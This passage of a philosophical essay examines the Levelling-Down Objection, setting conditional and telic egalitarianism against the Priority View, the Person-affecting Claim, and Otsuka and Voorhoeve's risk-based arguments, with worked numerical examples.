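Other egalitarians reject the second step of the argument. Andrew Mason proposed in 2001 that inequality is bad in itself, but only when it is to someone's disadvantage. Under this conditional egalitarianism, moving from the unequal state to everyone at 140 is better with respect to equality, because the worse-off half gain. A fall to everyone at 100 benefits nobody, so it is not better in any way. Conditional egalitarians can keep their judgement about the Divided World and agree with the critics about the disaster.

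*A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007) makes two arguments against this view. One is that it conflicts with the transitivity of "better with respect to equality", the principle that if one outcome is better than a second in this respect, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. We can illustrate the conflict with two people:

| | First person | Second person | Gap |
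|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Outcome Y | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Outcome Z | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Y is more equal than X and benefits the first person, so it is better than X with respect to equality. Z is more equal than Y and benefits the second person, so it is better than Y. By transitivity, Z should be better than X. But nobody is better off in Z than in X, so the conditional view implies that Z is not better than X.

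Defenders have tried to repair the view. According to *Positional conditional egalitarianism*, Nils Holtug added a clause to Mason's formulation about how further benefits would affect equality, but his version is inconsistent, and a better one would emphasise impartiality. Impartiality might help if we compare positions instead of particular people. The worse-off person is at 100 in X and 90 in Y, and the better-off person is at 200 in X and 120 in Y. Neither position improves, so Y is no longer better than X with respect to equality, and the example fails.

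But this change doesn't solve a related problem. An outcome with everyone at 140 is better than the unequal state with respect to equality. An outcome with everyone at 100 is just as equal, but on the conditional view it is not better than the unequal state in this respect. A conditional egalitarian could reply that the value of equality depends on which outcomes we are comparing. She would then have to give up the idea that each outcome contains a fixed amount of that value.

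*A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* also argues that nothing plausible explains why equality has to benefit someone before it can be valuable in itself, which seems to me the more serious problem. Fairness explains why fault and choice matter, but it doesn't seem to explain this condition. If it is unfair that half the people are at 100 and half at 200, it is hard to see how the unfairness could remain once the better-off half falls to 100. If the conditional egalitarian says that there is no point in equality unless the worse off gain, she seems to care about their gain, which the Priority View would explain more simply.

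In *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, Christiano and Braynen (2008) try to give the condition a deeper basis. They think the principle of equality should favour outcomes in which everyone is better off. For each situation, their ideal is to share the benefits of the distribution with the highest average equally. The further an outcome is from this ideal, the more unjust they consider it. They say it follows that an outcome is less unjust than another if it is better for some people and worse for none.

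In the Divided World, the highest average is 150, so the ideal is everyone at 150. Whether this ideal avoids the objection depends on how we measure distance from it. If we take one person from each half and add up how far each is from 150, the unequal state and everyone at 100 are both 100 units away. Christiano and Braynen therefore need a different measure. If we count only shortfalls from 150, the unequal state has a shortfall of 50, everyone at 100 has 100, and everyone at 140 has 20. Everyone at 140 is then the least unjust of the three states, and everyone at 100 is the most unjust.

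This attractive result explains why waste is unjust to people who could have had more. But after the disaster, there may be no way for anyone to be above 100. If the ideal depends on what is available, everyone at 100 now matches it, and the disaster has removed all the injustice. Christiano and Braynen could avoid this by judging both outcomes by the earlier ideal of 150, but they would then have to explain why people at 100 suffer an injustice when nobody is or could be better off.

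### Comparing equality only at a fixed total

Subramanian (2011), in *Are egalitarians really vulnerable to the Levelling-Down Objection and the Divided World*, argues that the objection works only against pure egalitarians. He defines a pluralist telic egalitarian as someone who holds that the more equal of two distributions with the same total is better, and that the one with the larger total is better when both are perfectly equal. Neither claim applies when we compare people at 10 and 100 with people at 10 and 10, because the totals differ and only one distribution is equal. Subramanian concludes that a pluralist can hold that inequality is bad in itself without saying that the second distribution is better in any way.

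But prioritarians can accept both claims too. If two people share a fixed total, an equal division gives the highest sum of *f*(level), and if everyone is equally well off, a larger total is always better. Subramanian's definition avoids the objection because it leaves out the claim that inequality is bad whatever the total, which Parfit's telic egalitarians believe and prioritarians deny. Subramanian thinks it is perverse to require egalitarians to hold this further belief just so that we can criticise them for it, but Parfit doesn't add it for that purpose. If the gap between 10 and 100 is bad in itself, it is bad in the outcome that contains it, and we can say so without comparing that outcome with another whose total is 110.

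Subramanian also offers an egalitarian defence of the equal state, in which everyone is at 145. He compares both states with a third, in which everyone is at 150 and the total is the same as in the unequal state. The third state is only mildly better than the equal one, because well-being is only slightly higher. But it is much better than the unequal one, because it is far more equal. The equal state is therefore better than the unequal one.

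On the average-gap formula, everyone at 150 is 5 units better than everyone at 145 and 50*k* units better than the unequal state, so the argument succeeds if *k* is above 0.1. Comparing everyone at 145 directly with the unequal state gives the same threshold, and adding the comparison with 150 doesn't tell us whether *k* is high enough. The argument also makes it harder for Subramanian to refuse to compare equality at different totals. To conclude that the equal state is better, he must weigh the inequality in the unequal state against the loss of well-being in the equal state. If he can do this when everyone would be at 145, it is unclear why he can't do it when everyone would be at 100, and conclude that this outcome has less inequality but a much greater loss of well-being.

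He could answer that he is ranking outcomes all things considered, and need not say that one is better in some respect. Moderates sometimes give a similar answer. They never prefer levelling down, so they ask why it should matter whether they call it better in one respect.

### Verdicts and the reasons for them

Parfit answers that a theory needs more than right verdicts. Suppose someone thinks it is in one way good when an earthquake kills exactly a thousand people, because a thousand is a round number, but adds that the deaths always outweigh this. She never welcomes an earthquake, and nobody could object to her conclusions about what to do. We should still reject her theory, because the roundness of the number isn't good in any way.

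Equality is much more plausibly valuable than round numbers are, and a Moderate can point to cases where it changes what she thinks best. But in those cases the worse off gain or avoid a loss, so concern for them could explain her verdicts just as well. Parfit suggests that people who consider the objection may find that the Principle of Equality misdescribes what they believed all along. They may have wanted the rich to have less only so that the poor could have more, and see no reason to want it when the poor gain nothing.

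In 1997, Parfit said that the objection had great force but was not decisive, and he still thought so in 2012, when he wrote that it is "not absurd" to call levelling down in one way better. His argument about verdicts shows that a Moderate can't avoid the question, but it doesn't show that Temkin's answer is wrong. The objection requires only the claim that nothing about levelling down is good. Critics who want to persuade Temkin often appeal to the more general Person-affecting Claim that an outcome cannot be worse in any way if it is worse for no one.

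## Whether an outcome can be worse if it is worse for no one

The Person-affecting Claim would give critics of equality a general reason for their objection to levelling down. If everyone is at 100 in one outcome, and half are at 100 and half at 200 in another, the second outcome is worse for no one. According to the claim, it then can't be worse in any way, so its inequality can't be bad, and telic egalitarians must be wrong to think that inequality is bad in itself.

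A weaker claim is only that such an outcome can't be worse all things considered. This is enough to refute Strong Egalitarians, but Moderates can accept it. Conditional egalitarians, who think inequality is bad only when it is to someone's disadvantage, can accept even the full claim. In the Divided World, the unequal state is worse than the equal one for the people at 100, so the full claim allows that it may be worse in some way.

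In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin calls the claim "the Slogan", because people usually invoke it without defending it. He finds it in many other arguments. Nozick, for example, imagines that thousands of basketball fans each pay twenty-five cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes rich. Nozick asks how anyone else could complain, since their shares have not changed. Temkin suspects we would find this argument less persuasive if Chamberlain's wealth had driven up the price of housing and medical care.

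### Reasons for accepting the claim

Parfit mentions two arguments for the claim. One starts from the meaning of "worse". We can easily see how an outcome could be worse for a particular person, but it may puzzle us how an outcome could be simply worse. Some philosophers suggest that we should explain the second idea in terms of the first. If we do, it seems that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody.

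But this depends on which facts the construction may use. Utilitarians need to know how much each person gains or loses, and prioritarians also need to know each person's level. The average-gap formula needs only those levels, since we can work out the gaps from them. An egalitarian can therefore say that she too builds "worse" out of facts about how well off people are. To exclude her, critics must add that we may not compare one person's level with another's, which is the point in dispute.

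The other argument appeals to contractualism, Scanlon's view that acts are wrong when they violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If people can reasonably reject a principle only because of how it affects them, someone at 100 can't reasonably reject one that lets others rise to 200 without making her worse off. This may show that raising them would not be wrong. But a telic egalitarian could agree and still think the outcome would be worse in one way.

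Temkin asks whether any theory of what is good for people would support the claim. Suppose that only conscious experiences are good or bad for us. The claim then implies that freedom and justice can make an outcome better only by improving someone's experiences, which few people believe. Suppose instead that our lives go well when we get what we want. Temkin quotes an example in which Parfit meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants him to recover. If the stranger recovers long after Parfit has forgotten him, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. We might therefore count only desires about our own lives. But Temkin imagines Jean, who strongly wants certain graves to be well tended and weakly wants some suntan oil. He thinks most of us would find it better to fulfil the stronger desire, though on the restricted theory this would not benefit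 Jean.

We could avoid these results by widening the theory, perhaps by adding freedom and justice to a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. The claim would then be easier to believe, but an egalitarian could ask to add equality to the list too. Critics can't use the claim against her until they show that equality doesn't belong there.

### Saints, murderers and people who would never exist

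Temkin's main counterexample concerns proportional justice, the idea that people should fare in proportion to how well they have lived. In one afterlife, to use invented figures, saints have a welfare level of 100 and mass murderers 20. In another, the saints are still at 100 but the murderers are at 150. The second afterlife is better for the murderers and worse for no one, and the saints may not know about it. Most of us still think something about it is bad.

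Parfit considers this Temkin's best example, but he thinks the comparison between the two groups is too close to the question whether inequality is bad. He therefore leaves out the saints and asks whether it is bad for the murderers alone to fare so well. Retributivists will say it is, even if nobody can catch the murderers, so that nobody does wrong by failing to punish them, and even if punishing them would benefit no one. They must then reject the Person-affecting Claim. Temkin adds that people can agree without thinking anyone deserves terrible suffering, as long as they think evil people should not live in bliss.

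Parfit himself doesn't believe in retribution, so he offers another example. Suppose someone says that the world would have been better if Hitler had secretly suffered for his crimes. We may disagree, but it seems inadequate to answer only that this would not have been better for Hitler. Parfit disagrees because he thinks we could deserve to suffer only if we were responsible for our own characters, and he thinks that idea makes no sense. If he came to think it did, he could not still reject retribution merely because it was good for no one. He asks why being good for no one should be enough of an objection to equality if it is not enough of an objection to retribution.

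This shows that people who share Parfit's reason for rejecting retribution don't reject it because of the Person-affecting Claim. It doesn't refute someone who would think Hitler's secret suffering pointless even if he had been fully responsible for his character. She can consistently apply the claim to both retribution and equality.

The Non-Identity Problem arises because our choices can affect who will exist as well as how well off people will be. Suppose one generation could either use up its resources and have children now, or conserve its resources and have different children a few years later. The first children would have lives worth living, but at a well-being level of only 60, while the later children would be at 100. If the parents would prefer to use up the resources, doing so would be worse for no one, because the children at 60 would otherwise never have existed. But most of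 us think it would be the worse outcome.

This example is harder to reject, because it doesn't depend on any view about desert. It also counts against the weaker claim, since we think the outcome is worse all things considered. But it doesn't settle what we should say when the same people exist in both outcomes. In a discussion transcribed by the University of Oxford, Parfit called the weaker claim plausible in such cases, though he rejected it as a general principle.

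A defender could limit the claim to cases in which the same people exist and questions of desert do not arise. Parfit's stipulations satisfy both conditions, so the limited claim would still imply that having half the people at 100 and half at 200 is in no way worse than having everyone at 100, which telic egalitarians deny. But the defender must explain why giving people what they don't deserve can make an outcome bad without making it bad for anyone, while mere unfairness can't. As Temkin points out, the defender can't use the claim itself to show that equality isn't another exception.

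### The objection without the claim

Parfit concludes in the lecture that the claim that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone has "less force than, and cannot be used to strengthen," the Levelling-Down Objection. A general principle can strengthen a particular judgement only if we have some independent confidence in the principle. Many people are less sure of this claim than they are that nothing good happens when the sighted lose their sight.

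In 2012, Parfit added that the levelling down objection does not assume that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one. He allowed that it might be better if we told the truth or kept our promises, even when this benefited no one. The objection assumes only that there would be nothing good about misfortunes that made everyone equally badly off.

Temkin doesn't understand how anyone could reject the claim and still find the objection crushing. He thinks that without the claim, critics can offer only an "insistent denial" of what egalitarians assert. Weber (2014), in a survey also titled *Prioritarianism*, reports that the most common way to support the objection is to insist that nothing can be better in any respect if no one is better off.

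We can find out whether a critic relies on the claim by asking her about the murderers. If she thinks it is bad that they are at 150, but sees nothing good in the better-off half falling to 100, her objection doesn't come from the claim. If her only argument against equality is the question "Better for whom?", she should also ask it about punishing the murderers. If the question doesn't settle that case, she needs another argument against equality.

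A critic who doesn't rely on the claim that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one must judge directly that levelling down is in no way good. Temkin also relies on a direct judgement when he says that the murderers' bliss is bad, so the critic's position isn't especially weak. Parfit suggests that people who thought they believed in equality really cared about the worse off. That would explain many of the cases that seemed to support the Principle of Equality without appealing to the principle. But his suggestion fits less well when someone complains about the comparison itself, as Andrea does when Rebecca gets more candy. It also can't show that levelling down is in no way good. If an egalitarian has considered it and still thinks unfairness is bad, the levelling down objection can't settle the disagreement.

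### Is inequality bad for the people who are worse off?

Egalitarians could instead accept the Person-affecting Claim and say that inequality is always bad for someone, namely the people who are worse off. Broome defends a view of this kind in *Weighing Goods* (1991). As Temkin reports, Broome accepts what he calls the principle of personal good, that an outcome is better if it is at least as good for everyone and definitely better for someone. He agrees that it may be bad if sinners come to fare better than saints, but says this is because the saints suffer an injustice, which is bad for them. On his view, people at 100 in the Divided World could similarly suffer an unfairness because others are at 200.

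Parfit returned to the Divided World in 2012 to answer views on which inequality is bad for the worse off. These views imply that Europeans who had never heard of America would have gained whenever better-off Americans became worse off, which Parfit thinks is a mistake about well-being.

Broome's defenders could reply that many things seem bad for us even if we never learn of them. If a woman's friends secretly despise her, her life may be worse than she thinks. But their contempt is about her and makes her friendships false, whereas the Americans' good fortune isn't about the Europeans and changes nothing in their lives. Suppose a guardian angel cares only about one European and can bring the Americans down to her level, but doing so would take one unit from her. If the unfairness is worse for her than losing that unit, the angel should do it. It is hard to believe that this would benefit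 her, though we might understand an angel who did it for the sake of fairness.

The view also implies that Parfit's figure of 100 already includes the harm that unfairness does to the people at that level, so they would rise a little if it disappeared. A disaster that struck only the Americans would then benefit the Europeans, so it would no longer be levelling down. But Parfit points out that inequality might also disappear in a way that made everyone worse off. If a plague left both continents at 50, Broome's defenders would have to say that the Europeans had gained something, though they had lost more. This is harder to believe than Temkin's view that the outcome is in one way fairer, though no one has gained.

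A case with murderers but no saints raises another difficulty for Broome. Being at 150 isn't bad for the murderers, so he can't say that anyone suffers an injustice. He answers that there is no injustice, because retributive justice concerns only how people fare relative to others. Temkin objects that justice would then be indifferent between everyone leading wonderful lives and everyone leading wretched ones, as long as decent people fared proportionately better than thugs. We also couldn't explain why a very severe punishment for a slight offence is unjust even if nobody else has committed a crime.

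### Persson's challenge to prioritarians

In *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare Diffusion*, a lecture to which Parfit responded, Ingmar Persson argues that prioritarians also believe in a value that is good for no one. He begins by noting that a given pleasure is as good for someone well off as for someone badly off. Prioritarians agree, but think the outcome is better if the pleasure goes to the worse-off person. With the logarithm as *f*, ten units for Tom, who is at 10, improve the outcome nearly six times as much as ten units for Ted, who is at 80. Each man would gain the same amount, so the extra improvement isn't an extra benefit to Tom or to anyone else.

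Temkin takes this to show that prioritarians and telic egalitarians both have to oppose the thinking behind the Person-affecting Claim. He thinks anyone drawn to that claim should also accept a principle he calls Improvement, on which a change improves an outcome only to the extent that it benefits people. Prioritarians have to reject Improvement, because they think equal benefits can improve outcomes by different amounts.

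Prioritarians can still accept the Person-affecting Claim when the same people exist in both outcomes. Since *f* rises with every benefit, the prioritarian's total can fall only if someone becomes worse off. Parfit notes that the Priority View can't conflict with the principle of personal good when we know what the outcomes will be. Persson is right that the extra weight is an impersonal value, so prioritarians can't object to equality on the ground that all value must correspond to what is good for people. But this weight applies to benefits that people receive, and levelling down benefits no one.

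This answer requires us to state the Priority View carefully. Weber shows that levelling down could count as an improvement if we multiplied each person's whole gain or loss by a factor set by her starting level. Suppose, with invented figures, that two people are at 200 and two at 100, and that the factor follows an inverse-square rule: 1 at 100, a quarter at 200 and a hundredth at 1,000. First, the two at 200 fall to 100, while one of those at 100 falls to 90 and the other rises to 1,000. The weighted gain is 900 and the weighted losses total 60. Then these last two return to 100, for a weighted gain of 12.3 and a weighted loss of 9. Each step counts as an improvement, but together they only bring the better off down to 100. Adding up *f*(level) avoids this, because each outcome then has a single total, however we reach it.

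Persson has a further argument, which concerns the average weight of benefits. We can illustrate it by taking one person from each half of the Divided World and using the square root as *f*:

| State | Sum of levels | Prioritarian total | Average weight of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 100, one at 200 | 300 | 24.14 | 0.080 |
| Both at 100 | 200 | 20 | 0.100 |
| Both at 50 | 100 | 14.14 | 0.141 |

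Persson thinks the Priority View combines two principles, one favouring a greater sum of benefits and the other a higher average weight. Levelling down removes the units of benefit with the least weight, so the average weight rises. It rises again if everyone then sinks to 50. On the second principle, both changes are in one way better. In the University of Oxford transcript, Parfit answers that his view appeals only to the total weighted sum, which falls each time. Weber agrees, and compares the higher average to a rise in the proportion of people who like scrambled eggs, which may also accompany levelling down but which prioritarians don't value.

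Brown reaches a conclusion like Persson's by analysing what "better in some respect" means. As Weber explains it, Brown holds that one outcome is better than another in some respect if it would be better all things considered were that the only relevant difference between them. Prioritarians prefer the more equal of two outcomes with the same sum, so they may seem committed to saying that levelling down is better in respect of equality. But narrowing the gap between two people while keeping the sum the same always benefits the one who is worse off. To a prioritarian, her gain is another relevant difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate equality.

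To defend his second principle, Persson considers outcomes with different numbers of people. One person might have 100 units, two people 50 each, or a hundred people 1 each. Persson says that utilitarians and egalitarians would think these outcomes equally good, since the sum is the same and none contains inequality. If we take the square root of each person's units, the prioritarian totals are 10, 14.1 and 100, so the last outcome is best. Persson infers that its higher average weight must make it better in one respect.

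Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, replies that Persson's argument also depends on the assumption that someone who doesn't care whether the average prioritarian value of benefits changes can't care whether their overall value changes. We have no reason to accept this. The overall value is the number of units of benefit multiplied by their average value, so a higher average can raise it. But someone who cares only about the overall value will see nothing good in a higher average when the overall value falls.

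Persson (2011), replying to Porter, says he doesn't find the Levelling-Down Objection serious. He thinks a worse problem is that the Priority View favours spreading well-being over as many people as possible, so that each gets very little. Parfit answers that he meant the view to apply only when the same people exist in every outcome, and that people who never exist are not badly off. Holtug, in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, also finds the view plausible for fixed populations. He says that without this restriction, it seems to imply that creating someone at a positive level is better than giving the same number of units to an existing person whose level is already positive. If the moral value of a person's well-being is its square root, creating someone at 25 would add 5 to the total value, while raising an existing person from 100 to 125 would add only about 1.2.

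## Two halves of a world, or two possible futures of one person

Suppose we have to choose for one person. She can live at 140 for certain, or she can take a gamble that gives her equal chances of living at 100 and at 200. The gamble's expected level, which is the average of the possible levels weighted by their probabilities, is 150. A prioritarian who uses the reciprocal formula must choose 140 for her, even though this is the worse prospect for the only person affected.

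The calculation is the same as for the Divided World. To apply the Priority View under risk, we multiply the *f* of each possible level by its probability, so the gamble's value is

½ *f*(100) + ½ *f*(200).

Here the two halves of the Divided World become two equally likely futures of one person. Under the reciprocal formula, the unequal state and the gamble are both as good as a certain 133.3. A prioritarian who uses the logarithm would accept this gamble in place of 140 but refuse it in place of 145. Whatever concave function she uses, she will sometimes choose a certain outcome over a gamble with a higher expected level.

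A telic egalitarian can choose the gamble for one person and the equal state for humanity. One person's life contains no inequality between people, so if we ignore everyone else, the egalitarian has no reason to give up ten units of that person's expected well-being.

### Two treatments, for one person or for a group

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) give the best-known version of this objection in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, where they compare one patient with a group. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) sets out their cases and replies to them.

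The patient is equally likely to develop either of two impairments. The very severe one would keep her lying down for much of each day, and the slight one would let her walk comfortably only for short distances. She can have only one of two treatments, and must take it before anyone knows which impairment she will develop. One would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, so that she could sit up but would need help to move about. The other would cure the slight impairment completely. She is indifferent between the treatments. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a morally motivated stranger could reasonably share her indifference, if he considers her apart from everyone else.

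Prioritarians must disagree. Suppose, using invented figures, that one treatment would raise the patient from 20 to 40 and the other from 80 to 100. The benefits are equally large and equally likely, but the reciprocal formula gives the first ten times as much weight. A prioritarian may even have to choose the first treatment when the patient would prefer the second for her own sake.

In the group, half the people will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one, and we must give everyone the same treatment. They all have the same preferences as the single patient. Here Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with prioritarians that we should treat the very severe impairment. We can state their argument in five steps:

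1. When we consider one person in isolation, it is reasonable to do what is expectably best for her, and to be indifferent if two treatments are expectably equally good.
2. In the group, we ought to treat the very severe impairment, although both treatments would do equal good in total.
3. So we have a reason to favour the worse off in the group that we lack in the one-person case.
4. On the Priority View, the importance of a benefit depends only on its size and the recipient's absolute level, and these are the same in both cases.
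5. So the Priority View cannot explain the difference, and we should reject it.

Porter denies the first step. He does not find it counterintuitive to protect the patient from the possibility of a life spent mostly in bed, even if she is indifferent or slightly prefers the other treatment. We may think it more important to help her if she develops the worse symptoms simply because they are worse. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite research in which people rated health conditions similarly whether they imagined themselves or someone else having them. Porter answers that rating a condition differs from judging which treatment a stranger ought to give.

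The evidence about groups is better, though also disputed. In a later handbook chapter, *Equality versus Priority* (the same title as Fleurbaey's article), Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite studies in which people gave much more weight to the worst off when benefits went to different people than when they chose between one person's possible futures. They acknowledge that Greg Bognar has criticised this reading. If their reading is right, many people do not apply a single prioritarian formula to both cases, but a prioritarian could reply that these people are mistaken about one of the cases.

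### Competing claims

The chapter explains the difference with a version of Nagel's family. A healthy child would be at level 60 in the city and 70 in the suburb, and a disabled child at 39 in the city and 30 in the suburb. If there are two children, one healthy and one disabled, Otsuka and Voorhoeve choose the city. If there is only one child, Cathy, who has an equal chance of either condition, her expected level is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb. They think her parents may then choose the suburb.

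If Cathy becomes disabled in the suburb, her parents can tell her that they balanced her possible gains against her possible losses and did the best they could for her with the information they had. In the case with two children, they could not say this to the disabled child, because only his sister stood to gain from the suburb. There are also competing claims in his case, unlike in Cathy's, and his is stronger than his sister's because he would gain nearly as much and is much worse off. In the chapter's terms, prioritarians overlook the unity of the individual, as Rawls thought utilitarians overlooked the separateness of persons.

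On this account, people who have never heard of each other can have competing claims. The strength of a person's claim depends on how much they stand to gain and from what level, relative to another person who might benefit instead. Nobody has to press a claim or know who the rival is. If an outsider could choose between the two states of the Divided World, the two halves would have competing claims, because one choice would give each person in the worse-off half 40 more units and the other would give each person in the better-off half 60 more.

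Without an outsider, nobody can satisfy either claim. We could still use claims to rank outcomes, as Adler does in his argument about Juan and Iris, by asking what someone should choose if they could. Competing claims would then support the equal state but not levelling down, since no one benefits from levelling down and so no one has a claim to it. But besides appealing to claims, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think inequality is unfair in itself, and they accept that levelling down is good in one respect.

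In his 2012 article, Parfit argues that we can believe in competing claims without caring about relative levels. Parfit's Claim Prioritarian thinks people have stronger claims the worse off they are, whoever else exists. A Claim Egalitarian thinks the strength of a claim depends on how someone compares with other actual people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve hold the second view, so Parfit thinks they have to say which people count. If everyone who ever lives counts, the strength of Tom's claim against Ted depends partly on how well off the Incas were.

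### Tom and Ted without knowing who is who

In Parfit's example, we can either raise Tom from 10 to 20 or raise Ted from 80 to 91. The choice becomes harder when we don't know which of them is badly off, and it is equally likely to be either. We can benefit whoever is at 10 or give a slightly greater benefit to whoever is at 80. In another version, Tom and Ted are either both at 10 or both at 80. We cannot ask either man what he would prefer.

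| | If the first possibility is true: Tom, Ted | If the second is true: Tom, Ted | Expected level of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite fates, help at the low level | 20, 80 | 80, 20 | 50 |
| Opposite fates, help at the high level | 10, 91 | 91, 10 | 50.5 |
| Same fate, help at the low level | 20, 20 | 80, 80 | 50 |
| Same fate, help at the high level | 10, 10 | 91, 91 | 50.5 |

Helping at the high level gives each man half a unit more in expectation. According to what Parfit calls the Probabilistic Principle of Personal Good, an act makes the outcome expectably better if it is expectably better for someone and expectably worse for no one. Utilitarians can appeal to this principle, but Prioritarians must reject it because they want to help at the low level. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who first pointed out this conflict, did not think it counted against the Priority View, and Parfit agrees.

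Parfit admits that it sounds very plausible that we can't be required to do what is expectably worse for everyone our acts could affect. He thinks we confuse this with the claim that we can't be required to do what would *actually* be worse for all of them. When Tom and Ted have opposite fates, the act that is expectably better for both is certain to be worse for one of them, and we know he will be the one who is very badly off. Parfit thinks it is irrelevant that we don't know whether he is Tom or Ted.

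This answer is convincing when the two men have opposite fates. It is weaker when they share a fate, because helping at the low level might then be worse for both. Parfit can say only that, if they are badly off, this help would be better for them, and that this may be reason enough to give it. The same is true if Tom is the only person we can affect.

He also argues that Tom's position does not depend on Ted. Whether or not Ted is involved, Tom has an equal chance of being at 10 or 80 before we act, and our acts would affect him in the same ways. If we help at the high level and Tom turns out to be at 10, he can complain that we should have helped him because he is so badly off. Otsuka thinks this complaint is justified when Ted has the opposite fate, even though the act gave Tom the better prospect. Parfit asks why it would not also be justified when Tom is alone.

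Otsuka and Voorhoeve could answer that Tom's complaint is different in the two cases. When Ted has the opposite fate, Tom can object that Ted, who was already at 80, received eleven units when Tom could have received ten. When Tom is alone, no one gained at his expense. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already thinks Ted's gain adds to Tom's complaint. *The priority view (2018)*, a defence against Otsuka and Voorhoeve, appeals to a comparison that does not need another person. It holds that the worse off are worse off than they themselves could have been, as our gambler at 100 would be.

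If most other people are at 50, egalitarians also have a reason to help Tom at the low level, even when he is the only person we can affect. For a similar reason, they may choose 140 for our gambler. Suppose a great many other people are all at 150. The gamble would leave her 50 units away from them whether she wins or loses, while 140 would leave her only 10 away. On the average-gap formula, an egalitarian should choose 140 if *k* is above 0.125.

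Otsuka and Voorhoeve therefore ask us to set other people's levels aside. Voorhoeve compares this to how Galileo set aside air resistance to see how a feather would fall. They might agree that we should help at the low level once we take inequality into account, so they are objecting to the prioritarian's reason for helping.

To test the reason on its own, Parfit imagines that either everyone will suffer greatly or everyone will be very happy, with equal probability. We can relieve some of the suffering if it occurs, or add slightly more to the happiness if it occurs. Neither outcome would involve inequality, but he still thinks we should relieve the suffering. Voorhoeve objected that suffering and being badly off are different things. Parfit agrees, and imagines Ruth, who is in great pain from the freezing wind on a summit but is better off at that moment than Jane, because her achievement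 and the sublime view outweigh the pain. If relieving suffering always came first, we should help Ruth rather than give Jane a slightly greater benefit. Parfit thinks we can plausibly deny this and claim instead that people have priority because they are badly off.

We could make the same test with his original figures. Suppose that either everyone on both sides of the ocean will be at 100 or everyone will be at 200, and that we can instead make sure everyone is at 140. Many people would be drawn to the safer choice, but this may be a habit carried over from gambles with money, since the subjects in Greene and Baron's experiments were cautious about gambles in utility too.

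### The same loss to a different person

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's second argument is meant to work even if we should give extra weight to one person's worse futures. Suppose that, with this weight added, a gamble's possible gain to one person only just outweighs her possible loss. If the possible gain would instead go to one person and the possible loss to another, they think the loss should count for more than it did for one person, and that we should therefore refuse the gamble. They call this a shift in weight, and think the separateness of persons requires it.

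In Parfit's example, Jack is 40 and has a choice of two treatments. One would let him live to 70. The other has equal chances of letting him live to 90 or only to 60. Each year is an equal benefit, and the risky treatment gives him five more years in expectation. With γ at 3, his possible gain of twenty years counts about 9 per cent more than his possible loss of ten, so a prioritarian would slightly prefer the risky treatment. Now suppose that it is Jill who might live to 90 rather than 70, while Jack might live to 60 rather than 70. The weighted gain and loss are the same as before, so on this version of the Priority View the risky treatment is still slightly better.

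Porter answers that a prioritarian can deny that anything should change. In his view, giving more weight to losses at lower levels, as she does, is already a plausible response to the separateness of persons. He reports David Brink's objection to a stronger requirement. If only gains to the same person could make up for her losses, we could hardly ever justify a policy under which some people gain and others lose. Otsuka and Voorhoeve make only the weaker claim that losses to someone else are harder to justify.

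Parfit gives a different answer. He first argues that the shift cannot be about how good outcomes are. Suppose Jack's living to 90 rather than 70 does more good than his living to 70 rather than 60, and Jill's living to 90 rather than 70 does less good than those ten years do for Jack. Then twenty years for Jack must do more good than twenty years for Jill. That can't be right, because Jill's well-being matters as much as Jack's. *Equality versus Priority* later concedes a similar point about inequality. If Jill would live to 70 anyway when both chances are Jack's, the two cases have the same two possible patterns of lifespans, so a concern for final levels can't distinguish them.

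He then accepts the shift and explains it in terms of people's prospects. On his revised view, our reasons to benefit people are stronger the worse off they are, and also the worse off they can be expected to be.

| Treatment | Jack's life expectancy | Jill's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe treatment | 70 | 70 |
| Risky treatment, both chances Jack's | 75 | 70 |
| Risky treatment, the gain Jill's and the loss Jack's | 65 | 80 |

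The risky treatment adds five expected years in total in both cases. But when Jack bears the loss and Jill gets the gain, Jack's prospects are worse than anyone's would otherwise be, so our reason to choose the risky treatment is weaker in that case. Parfit concludes that it *may* then be weaker than our reason to choose the safe treatment.

Whether it is weaker depends on the figures. Suppose we apply the same function, with γ at 3, to lifespans and to life expectancies, and count the two parts equally. The risky treatment is then better whether both chances are Jack's or the gain is Jill's, because a person who might live to 90 has so much to gain. If the longer life would end at 83, the risky treatment is slightly better when both chances are Jack's, but worse when the gain is Jill's. This fits Otsuka and Voorhoeve's claim, which is about a gain that only just outweighs a loss once we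 have counted everything that matters.

Parfit also uses the revised view to explain why we should sometimes toss a coin. If we can save either Jack or Jill, and the one we save will live to 80 while the other dies at 40, tossing a coin gives each a life expectancy of 60. He thinks a prioritarian should prefer this to saving Jack outright, because it raises Jill's life expectancy by twenty years, and her prospects would otherwise be worse than Jack's.

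*Equality versus Priority* calls this revised view more plausible than versions that consider only final levels or only expected ones, but still rejects it. The view can still require us to choose against Cathy's expected interests. It also can't explain why we should have a stronger reason to help people at the low level when two people have opposite fates than when they share the same fate. Tom's and Ted's expected levels are the same in both versions of Parfit's example, and so is the expected sum of their weighted levels. But one of them ends up worse off than the other only when their fates are opposite.

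The chapter's preferred view is egalitarian and builds on Fleurbaey's work. For each possible outcome, we find the level that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, and then average these levels over the possible outcomes. Using the reciprocal formula to find these levels, we can compare this view with the Priority View in four cases. The last two columns give the certain level that would be as good as the risk or the inequality. The alternative is always 140 for everyone concerned.

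| Case | Priority View | Fleurbaey's egalitarian view |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people at 100, half at 200 | 133.3 | 133.3 |
| One person with equal chances of 100 and 200 | 133.3 | 150 |
| Equal chances that everyone is at 100 or everyone is at 200 | 133.3 | 150 |
| A coin decides which half is at 100 and which at 200 | 133.3 | 133.3 |

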